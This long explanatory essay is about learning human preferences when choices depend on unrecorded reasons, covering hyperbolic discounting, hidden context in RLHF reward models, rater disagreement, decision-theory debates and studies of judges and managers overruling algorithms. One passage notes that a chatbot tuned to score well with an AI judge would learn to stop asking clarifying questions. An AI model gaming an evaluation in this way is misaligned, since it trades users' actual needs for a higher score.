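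The essay *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) recounts a finding by the psychologist George Ainslie from the early 1980s. Many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but the same people would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine, even though this is the same choice moved three months into the future. Under exponential discounting, the standard model, each month of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction, so moving both dates equally can't change the choice. No discount rate fits both answers, so a learner limited to exponential discounting has to treat one of them as an error.

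Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, shows that a person could give both answers for a good reason. A promised reward may never arrive, perhaps because the person who promised it dies or goes bankrupt. Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance per month that the promise fails. If λ is constant and known, the chance that the promise survives for t months is exp(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. But people rarely know the hazard rate. Suppose instead that the person spreads her belief over possible rates according to an exponential distribution with mean k:

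f(λ) = (1/k) · exp(−λ/k)

She should then discount a reward by its average chance of surviving, taken over all the rates she considers possible:

discount(t) = ∫ (1/k) · exp(−λ/k) · exp(−λt) dλ

The integral runs from zero to infinity. The two exponentials combine into exp(−λ(1/k + t)), whose integral is 1/(1/k + t). Multiplying by 1/k gives

discount(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to impatient choices. If k is 0.25 per month, $100 in six months is worth $100/2.5, or $40, today, so she takes the $50 now. If both payments come three months later, the $50 is worth $28.57 today and the $100 is worth $30.77, so she prefers to wait for the $100.

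The later choice matters only if the promise survives the first three months, and one that does is probably one of the safer ones. In this example, her average estimate of the hazard rate falls from 0.25 to 0.14 per month after the promise survives three months. The exact curve depends on the exponential prior, but any uncertainty about a constant hazard rate makes the discount rate fall with delay.

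Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, distinguish comparing a near choice with a distant one from returning to the same choice as time passes. Sozou's argument explains reversals only in the first case, so it does not explain why someone decides in January to save for Christmas and then spends the money in July. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it predicts the opposite, because a person who has seen the promise survive should become more patient. In the example above, her preference does not change. After three months with both offers still open, the $100 is worth $53.85 to her, 7.7% more than the $50, the same margin as at the start.

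They offer a different hidden reason for people who do change course. A blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or by a blackberry bush, where the fruit is more nourishing but probably ripens later. Either crop might ripen early. At first, the chance of early blackberries adds a good deal to their appeal. As days pass without any, that chance shrinks until the raspberries become the better bet, and the bird rightly switches. An observer whose model gives each crop one fixed ripening date would wrongly conclude that the bird had lost patience.

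Dasgupta and Maskin don't excuse every reversal in this way. They suggest that evolution shaped such urges for typical situations and that the urges can mislead people in unusual ones, which is why some savers use Christmas accounts that they can't draw on early.

Some evidence suggests that doubts about delivery play a part in ordinary impatience. Takahashi and colleagues, in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007), asked people to estimate their chance of receiving a delayed reward. The estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, as Sozou's theory predicts, and people whose estimates fell faster also discounted delayed rewards more steeply. This correlation can't establish that the doubts cause the impatience. Other hidden reasons also lead to the same curve. Story and colleagues show that a person who could invest the money at simple interest should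 discount hyperbolically even if she has no doubts about delivery.

Building hyperbolic discounting into a learner as a bias does help. In the simulation of Alice, who left her task until the last day, Steinhardt and Evans also ran a model that allowed for this bias, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias, at only roughly the right strength, still did better than one that assumed noise. But their simulated people actually had the biases that the learners were built to assume.

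If the person's real reason is that the promised money might not arrive, the same learner will fit her answers perfectly but attribute them to the wrong cause. It will predict that she will give in and take the $50 when the three months are up. An assistant trying to help might then lock her money away to protect her from herself. If the bank holding it began to look unsafe, she couldn't withdraw it, even though the worry about not getting her money was the reason for her original choices.

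### Hidden context in preference data

In the examples so far, one person's choices varied with something the learner didn't record. Pooled data from many people raise the same problem. If one of five commuters always takes the longer route, it accounts for one trip in five, the same share as for a single commuter who takes it only on Tuesdays to visit a friend. Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2%, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away.

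Developers of chatbots rely heavily on pooled data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann model with two options.

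*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater is, which instructions she followed and what information she had that the system lacked. One of the paper's examples is a rater whose preferences depend on the day of the week.

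A reward model fitted in the usual way provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

Fitting adjusts each response's score until its predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing without limit. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate.

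Suppose raters compare three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. Newcomers to physics make up 60% of the raters, and physics students make up the other 40%. The numbers under each group show how much its members value each explanation. The reward model has no information about who belongs to which group.

| Explanation | Newcomers (60%) | Students (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
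| Plain | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Intermediate | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Technical | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The plain explanation beats each of the others by 60% to 40% and has the highest average value. But the reward model gives its top score to the intermediate one, which wins every comparison with the technical explanation. If the developers removed the technical explanation from the data, the plain one would come first. The ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the raters saw.

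A chatbot that could tell newcomers from students could give newcomers the plain explanation and students the intermediate one, for an average value of 6.8. Giving everyone the same response always achieves less, even if that response is the intermediate explanation, which one could defend as a compromise because neither group ranks it last. Averaging does not help the commuter, because the direct route has both the higher Borda count and the higher average value across the week but is still the wrong route on Tuesdays.

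Strong preferences held by a few people are particularly easy to lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Poorer students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for people on low incomes, while richer students find the information a slight nuisance. If 80% of the raters are rich, the reward model learns to favour responses that leave it out. If the information is worth 10 to a poor student and −1 to a rich one, its average value is 1.2, and the chatbot should mention it. If it is worth only 2 to a poor student, the average is −0.4, and the chatbot should not. The raters' comparisons are the same in both cases, because they report which response they prefer but not by how much.

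Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. They warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could lead a system to cater to the people with the most extreme views.

Sometimes the hidden context does little harm. If it shifts the value of every response by independent random amounts from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution, the reward model still ranks responses by average value. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adds another case. If every rater would rank one response above another in every context, the reward model will too. A reward model trained on pooled ratings can therefore reflect a concern that nobody labels, as long as every rater shares it strongly enough to decide the comparison.

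Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case in which they knew the hidden context. A dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons from raters who looked for helpful answers with comparisons from raters who looked for harmless ones. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without marking which comparisons came from which half, so the third had to fit two sensible instructions as if they were a single inconsistent preference. They then gave each model a safe response and a harmful one to prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, the one trained on helpfulness 52.4%, and the combined one 25.1%.

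The proposed remedy is a reward model that learns a range of scores for each response and favours responses that score acceptably even near the bottom of their range. At best, this cut the combined model's rate to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Wider ranges could be a sign that raters had applied different standards, though a person would still have to work out what those standards were.

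Later work has mostly kept the theorem and examined its limits. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise across prompts, which obscures the voting rule they follow in practice. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing the ideal case, and is only a rough guide to any particular chatbot. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the strategy with the highest total value loses because it is never the best answer to any single question. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, has the same aggregation problem.

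### Why raters disagree

The theorem leaves open how much of the disagreement in real data has a reason behind it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets that kept each rater's individual judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

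The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. These were among the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
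| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree about a pair of responses for several reasons, so the categories overlap. Most of the categories seem to involve considerations missing from the reward model's input. A rater who wants a short answer may be in a hurry, and one who wants less technical detail may be new to the subject, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what such a server does, and the other began to act like one. Raters could reasonably prefer either, depending on how they read the prompt.

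Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes, and that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of them. The evidence is indirect. To check their categories, three of the researchers assigned causes to 50 new examples from each dataset, and their agreement was only moderate. They inferred the raters' reasons from the text without asking the raters, much as a value learner does, so they could recognise only the reasons they could think of.

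Their results on reward models don't depend on those judgments. The standard models preferred one response about as decisively when raters were split as when they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's vote. The researchers used the gap between a model's scores for two responses to guess whether the pair had split the raters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the guesses from the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that learned a range of scores and trained on the full spread of votes did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, but were still often wrong.

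Automated evaluation has the same weakness. Developers often use one language model to grade another's responses. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the response pairs on which raters disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible readings and 6.94 to those that asked the user for clarification. A chatbot tuned to score well on such a test would learn not to ask the question that could reveal the missing consideration.

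Later surveys largely accept that disagreement between raters can carry information, and focus on how to separate that information from error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the task and the raters, and distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for developers to release each rater's labels, but concedes that real differences are still hard to tell from mistakes in practice. It also cites an analysis which found that, after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their raters were. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether two groups of raters disagreed or each rater answered at random.

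*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of these judgments don't express a preference at all. A rater with no view on two responses still has to click on one of them, and another may make up a preference on the spot. The paper recommends excluding these answers or giving them less weight. To identify them, it suggests looking for raters who answer the same question differently on another occasion (low test-retest reliability) and for extreme variation on material that offers no plausible basis for a preference.

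These are sensible precautions against careless raters, but the commuter could fail both tests. She would usually give different answers if asked to choose between her two routes on a Tuesday and again on a Wednesday. Someone checking her answers who knew only that one route takes 10 minutes and the other 15 would see no plausible reason for the change. He might then discard the Tuesday answers, even though they are the only evidence in the data that she has a friend.

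## Whether every odd choice can be excused by a hidden reason

The checker who discards the commuter's Tuesday answers relies on the rule that someone who answers the same question in two different ways is unreliable. To apply this rule, he first has to decide what counts as the same question. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

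In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the fruit bowl and takes nothing, but she would have taken that same apple if the bowl had held a second one. This violates condition α, a standard axiom under which an option that a person picks from a large set must still be her pick when the set shrinks, provided that the option remains. The violation disappears once the description includes "taking the last one", because taking the last apple and taking one of two are then different options.

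A learner whose model lacks that description might observe her at ten dinners, five with one apple left and five with more. She takes an apple at five of the ten. If the model's only options are "take an apple" and "take nothing", she has chosen each equally often, so the Boltzmann formula gives them equal value and she appears not to care about apples. In fact she likes them and has followed the same rule every time.

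A menu can also affect a choice by giving the diner information. In an older example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but chooses steak when it also offers frog's legs. He infers that a kitchen that prepares frog's legs can probably cook a good steak. His tastes haven't changed, only his belief about the cook. The model of the diner lacks the causal link between the menu and the quality of the steak, whereas the model of the guest lacked the concept of good manners.

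### Redescribing the options

If a better description can rescue the guest, perhaps some description can rescue anyone. The philosopher John Broome used this possibility against a view that goes back to David Hume, on which no preference is irrational in itself and people go wrong only by holding preferences that conflict. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

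1. Rational preferences are transitive: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
2. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences run in a circle, but he can explain them. He would feel like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, and he enjoys looking cultured when he picks Rome over the mountains.
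3. Maurice can satisfy transitivity if "staying at home" is really two outcomes, one in which he has turned down Rome and one in which he has turned down the mountains. His preferences then run in a line, from the first kind of staying at home to Rome, then the mountains, then the second kind.
4. If people may always split outcomes like this, transitivity never rules anything out.
5. Something must therefore limit the splitting. Either some splits are illegitimate, or rationality sometimes requires a person to be indifferent between the two halves.
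6. Both limits condemn particular preferences as irrational in themselves, which the Humean cannot accept.

Broome concludes that the Humean must either allow any pattern of preferences whatsoever or give up the view.

The fourth step can be checked by counting. Maurice faces three pairs of options, so if he is never indifferent, there are eight ways he could choose. Transitivity rules out the two in which his preferences form a circle. Once "staying at home" is split into two outcomes, transitivity rules out none, because no chain of comparisons leads back to its starting point. An explanation that fits all eight patterns equally well gives no reason to expect the one that occurred.

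Someone determined to excuse the commuter could go further and give each of her 50 mornings its own description. A perfectly rational commuter could then have produced any of the more than a thousand trillion possible sequences of routes. Even the two trips that were ordinary slips would have reasons. A learner that reasoned this way would never find a mistake, so it could never help her correct one.

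The guest's excuse is better because it applies to more than one dinner. If she avoids taking the last of anything, she should also refuse the last biscuit and take an apple when the host brings out another bowl. If she is only being polite, she might take the last apple when she is alone. Any of these predictions could fail. Mamou discusses a related proposal by the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that preferences depend on the properties of outcomes. A property such as being the last one can recur with biscuits or chairs, unlike being "the apple on the evening of the 4th".

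### Which reasons count

Broome sets a limit with his principle of individuation, which counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are a sensible reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one from a full bowl, and the friend's company is a sensible reason to distinguish one drive along the longer route from another. If the commuter took that route only on even-numbered dates, and nothing else about those dates mattered to her, all the drives would count as the same outcome under the principle, and her choices would be inconsistent.

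However, somebody has to judge which differences are sensible, and will probably rely on their own values. Indonesian officials who dismissed the water temples as a "rice cult" would have seen no rational reason to prefer a planting date chosen by a temple. Broome's principle refers to what is actually rational, regardless of what an official thinks, but the official would have been the one applying it. A designer who writes a list of permissible reasons into a learner has to make the same kind of judgment.

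James Dreier proposed a test that relies more on the person. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers the mountains to staying at home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice had not noticed the circle, or had noticed it and did not care, his preferences would be irrational. Dreier would also ask him to imagine an impossible choice, between going to the mountains and staying at home after turning down Rome. The line of preferences in the third step implies that Maurice should prefer to stay at home, so his answer can confirm or undermine the excuse.

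Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing more than staying at home, and Rome more than skiing, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Rome is the outcome that needs splitting, so she can fail Dreier's test about staying at home even though her choices make sense. One could ask about every possible split, but this takes many more questions and puts the burden of proof on the person. Mamou also doubts that answers about impossible choices can justify anyone's preferences, although they may be evidence.

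His own answer to Broome is that decision theory starts from a description of the problem, which is assumed to include everything the person cares about. Decision theory therefore cannot determine whether a description is legitimate, and he calls for a separate theory of how people represent their choices. This is a reasonable defence of decision theory, but the designer of a learner still has to choose a description before such a theory exists.

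### Why simplicity does not settle it

"She visits someone on Tuesdays" is a shorter explanation than a separate excuse for each of 50 mornings. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a designer cannot avoid judging people's reasons by having the learner choose the simplest explanation of their behaviour, even if the learner already knows exactly how a person would act in every situation.

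They divide an explanation into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including all her biases. The explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is her complete pattern of behaviour. For any reward at all, some planner makes the equation true. Three explanations are particularly easy to construct:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless of the reward.
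- She is perfectly rational, and her reward is one point for doing whatever π prescribes and zero for anything else.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her planner always picks the worst action, and her reward penalises exactly what she does.

For the commuter, these mean that she drives by rote, that she wanted to take every route she took, or that she hated every route but took it anyway. All three predict her behaviour perfectly.

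Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that specifies a planner and a reward can produce π with one more short step, applying the planner to the reward. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each of the three odd explanations adds only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest available.

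Another problem is that an explanation with both the goal and the skill reversed can fit the same behavior. Suppose a sensible explanation is that the commuter seeks her friend's company with reasonable skill. The reversed explanation is that she tries to avoid her friend and fails in a perfectly systematic way. The reversed version takes only a few more lines to write, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either. An assistant that accepted the reversed version would try to keep the commuter away from her friend.

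Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. One could invent a language that encodes the true explanation as a single symbol. They conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the odd ones, and support this by pointing to how much detail a full account of human bias would require. In experiments on anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The mirror-image problem does not depend on this conjecture.

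Their remedy is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, since observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree when someone else has made a mistake, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The Boltzmann model also contains one, because it requires β to be positive and so excludes anyone who systematically chooses what she likes least.

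A learner that is missing a consideration can go wrong even with a good normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner a complete list of states and the person's behaviour in each. The time-only learner has neither, since it observes only the commuter's average behaviour over mornings that differ in ways it cannot represent. Suppose its designer knows how reliable she is and fixes β at the correct value of 0.733. This determines how much of her behaviour the learner attributes to error, but the learner still has to explain why she took the direct route only four times as often as the longer one. It therefore concludes that she minds each minute 38% as much as she really does.

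If the learner can freely invent hidden considerations, it can attribute any apparent mistake to a reason it has not seen. The assumption that people are mostly rational then rules out very little. To be useful, the assumption has to limit the hidden reasons as well as the errors.

### When hidden knowledge can be ruled out

Hidden reasons are easier to test when they concern facts. One possible explanation is that the commuter listens to traffic reports and takes the longer route when the direct one is blocked. The longer route should then have been quicker on those mornings, but the travel records show that it took five minutes longer every time, so this explanation is wrong. She may still take that route for her friend's company, since that wouldn't require her to arrive sooner.

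Hidden knowledge can excuse any choice unless there is a record of how things turned out, or some other limit on what the person might have known. Deb and Renou (2021) describe a result by Shmaya and Yariv about someone who receives private signals and repeatedly reports which state of the world she thinks most likely. Unless the observer assumes some limit on those signals, Bayesian updating can explain every possible sequence of reports. The observer can always suppose that she had just received a signal that made her report the best guess. Each member of a group with private signals can be excused in the same way, even if they all share the same goals.

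Deb and Renou show how much changes if people are known to have the same information. In their example, two employers read the same six applications, and each wants to interview only productive candidates.

| Candidate | First employer's decision | Second employer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| First man | Invites | Invites |
| Second man | Invites | Rejects |
| Third man | Rejects | Rejects |
| First woman | Rejects | Rejects |
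| Second woman | Rejects | Invites |
| Third woman | Invites | Invites |

The employers may set different bars for how likely a candidate must be to do well. The first employer invites the second man and the second employer does not, so the first must have the lower bar. But the second woman's result implies that the second employer has the lower bar. Both cannot be true if the employers read the files the same way and each applies a single bar to everyone. An observer can therefore refute this explanation with just two candidates, without seeing the files or knowing how good the candidates are.

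The choices do fit if each employer has one bar for men and another for women, which Deb and Renou treat as suggestive evidence of discrimination. They also find that hidden information can again explain every pattern if the assumption of shared information is weakened so that employers agree only on whether each file is good or bad news, and may differ over how strong the news is.

Outcome data provide another way to test for hidden knowledge. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) considers an observer who sees how often a person makes each choice from many different menus, and how things turn out. Under certain conditions, the observer can work out what private information the person had and whether her beliefs were accurate given that information. One condition is that the information does not depend on the menu. Luce and Raiffa's diner does not meet this condition,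 because he learns about the kitchen from the menu.

### The bail judges of New York

Duraj's method needs records of the same person choosing from many menus, and such records are rare. Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022) develops a test for people who make the same kind of decision repeatedly. He applies it to New York City judges who decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Under the city's system, they are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

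A judge who seems to make a bad decision may have noticed something in the courtroom that nobody recorded, or she may care about things other than risk. If she detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether he would have missed a court date. Rambachan proves that, without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions could come from a rational judge with accurate beliefs. He needs two assumptions to show otherwise from the data.

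The first is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some of a defendant's recorded characteristics affect the judge's decision only through her estimate of risk. For example, she may be harsher towards defendants of one race or age group, but a record of missed court dates matters to her only as evidence that the defendant will miss another. Her preferences then set one risk threshold for each combination of race and age, and she releases the defendants she judges to be below it.

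The second restriction is a limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear. Cases reach judges more or less at random within each courtroom and shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with clean records, all of the same race and age group. The lenient judge releases 90, and nine of them fail to appear. If all ten she detained would also have failed to appear, the total would be 19, so 19 is the upper limit. The strict judge releases 60, and four of them fail to appear. Her defendants are similar, so the same limit applies, and at most 15 of the 40 she detained would have failed to appear, or 37.5%.

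Now suppose that the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age group who have long records, and that 45% of them fail to appear. If her beliefs are accurate, her threshold must be at least 45%, because she released this group. But it can be no higher than 37.5%, because she detained the defendants with clean records. Even if she observed something in the courtroom about every one of these people, that could not resolve the contradiction, because if she had used the information well, those she detained would have been riskier than those she released.

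Rambachan calls this a misranking, and shows that under his assumptions a judge's decisions are rational if and only if they contain no misrankings. The example also shows why he needs both restrictions. If a long record could affect the judge's preferences directly, she could have a separate threshold for each group. Without the lenient judge's results, no one could rule out that all 40 detained defendants would have failed to appear if released.

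He tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. To make the comparisons manageable, he sorted defendants into ten levels of risk, using a prediction model trained on people whom other judges had released. He then repeated the test with different assumptions about which characteristics could directly affect a judge's preferences. The table gives the share of judges whose decisions failed the test, before and after correcting for the false alarms that arise from testing many judges at once.

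| Characteristics that may affect preferences | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

After the correction, between five and eight of the 25 judges made systematic mistakes, depending on the assumption. Rambachan interprets these numbers as lower bounds. The journal version, Rambachan (2024), also reports that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about "misconduct risk".

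The judges who passed may also have made mistakes. The limits on detained defendants can be too loose to reveal a misranking, and sorting people into ten risk levels can hide errors within a level. Giving judges more reasons to treat defendants differently should make their decisions easier to excuse, yet the last row has the highest failure rate. This is probably because Rambachan recalculated the risk levels for each version, so the rows do not compare identical groups.

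Where the mistakes could be measured, the judges had responded too little to the difference in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants. For every judge who failed, the largest misranking involved defendants near one end of the risk scale. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced these judges only for defendants at the two ends. This did at least as well as the judges' own decisions however he weighed unnecessary detention against missed court dates, and up to 20% better on a worst-case measure of social welfare. Letting the algorithm make all the decisions did up to 25% worse under some weightings, perhaps because the judges had useful private information about the defendants in the middle.

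A judge can fail the test because she made mistakes or because the exclusion restriction is false. Rambachan suggests defending such a restriction by following earlier research, by checking whether the results change under other restrictions, or by appealing to social or legal rules about what ought to influence the decision. The last approach is close to Broome's principle and carries the same risk of replacing the decision-maker's values with the observer's.

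The test allows a judge to have any private information about risk, but no private reason to mind detention more in one case than in another. A judge might learn in court that a defendant is the only carer for a young child, and release him even though he may well not return. If she does this often enough, the test will count her compassion as a mistake about risk. That may be fair if she was told to consider only whether defendants will return. But nobody has told the commuter to consider only travel time, and a learner that applied the same restriction to her would count all nine visits to her friend as errors.

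## How often people who overrule a model know something it does not

Most of the commuter's detours had a reason that a route planner that models only travel time could not represent. A learner cannot infer this about a new person in advance. It needs a base rate from elsewhere for how often people who depart from a model's recommendations have a reason that the model lacks.

The closest measurements come from studies of professionals who can overrule a statistical prediction. These studies mostly concern information the algorithm has no entry for, such as a defendant's mental illness. Missing information is a lesser limitation than a concept the model cannot express, because a designer could add a column for the illness. The studies also judge each decision by a particular outcome, and the professional may have cared about something else.

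### The broken leg

The standard example of a good reason to overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote about clinical and statistical prediction in 1954. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but a man who has just broken his leg will not go to the cinema.

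Clinicians are usually criticized for seeing too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that justify overruling a formula. An invented example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose a professional and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction in the same 100 cases. Five cases contain a real broken leg, and the formula gets all five wrong. It is right in 76 of the other 95. The professional correctly overrules the formula in those five cases, but she also overrules it in 20 ordinary cases that seem exceptional to her. If the formula was right in 16 of those 20, she gets those 16 wrong and corrects the other four by luck. She ends up with 69 correct predictions, compared with 76 for the formula alone.

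Of her 25 overrides, nine turned out well, and only five had a reason behind them. A researcher who compares her with the formula sees that she was right 69 times and the formula 76 times. Those totals don't show how often her overrides had a reason behind them, which is the learner's base rate of five in 25.

### Hiring managers and a coloured test score

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire for a routine service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had bought an online test that rates each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating and were free to hire against it. The data from after testing began cover 445 managers, about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires.

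The ratings predicted how long people stayed. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed an average of 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences are sizeable, given that the median worker left after 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues count an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the applicants' ratings. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those hires should have stayed longer. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and "not only because they have superior private information". Some exceptions may still have been well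 founded, but the others outweighed them.

The records do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down offers looks the same as one who passed them over. Some of the apparent exceptions were probably not overrides.

The outcome in this study is how long a worker stays. A manager might reasonably have accepted a shorter stay for faster work, so Hoffman and colleagues also looked at output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the hired workers. They found no sign that exceptions led to higher output. The workers did their tasks individually, so a manager had little reason to hire a slow worker to raise the team's output.

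Other motives would still count as errors. A manager who wanted to give a chance to someone out of work for years would appear biased in the results. This is fair from the firm's point of view, since the firm pays for the hire and decides what counts as a good hire.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses bail decisions to test whether machine learning can improve human decisions, because a judge has to predict what a defendant would do if released. It is the best-known evidence that an algorithm can predict misconduct better than a judge working alone. It does not show whether judges who see the algorithm's advice improve on it when they make the final decision.

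*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines that question using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age, criminal record and current charges, and recommends detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

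Some of these overrides show only that a judge is more lenient or more strict than the algorithm's designers. To remove that difference, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 90% of defendants, they compare her with a rule that releases the 90% with the lowest predicted risk. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a more lenient cutoff does exactly as well as the rule. She does worse only if the people she released were more likely to miss a court date or be arrested again than the people the rule would have released.

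The rule would have freed some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate the misconduct rate under the rule. Since cases reach judges more or less at random, as in New York, they could plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extend the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They did this for each of several cut-offs on the risk score.

The result depends heavily on this extrapolation. Without any assumption about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, the share was still at least 87%.

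Angelova and colleagues' main estimate, unchanged in the 2025 journal version, is that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the margin of error includes anything from about 41% upwards.

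The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, while the estimated rate if everybody had been released is 14.7%. The judges therefore released a slightly riskier group than average. Releasing everybody would still have led to more misconduct, roughly 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free.

These are percentages of judges, but a learner needs the percentage of overrides that had a sound reason. The professional in the invented example would be among the 90%, although she had a sound reason one time in five. A judge among the 10% may also have made many groundless overrides, as long as her good ones outweighed them. A much lower share of New York judges failed Rambachan's test, but a judge passes that test if any private information about risk could explain the judge's decisions.

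### The judges who beat the algorithm

The minority's success does not seem to be luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the two halves after correcting for statistical noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and gave similar weight to the facts it uses.

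The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from those recorded facts alone, so that they could look for the effect of other information. The better judges did better than the model's imitation of them, so whatever they added beyond the recorded facts was useful. The weaker judges were also responding to something the algorithm lacked, but it made their decisions less accurate than the model's imitation of them.

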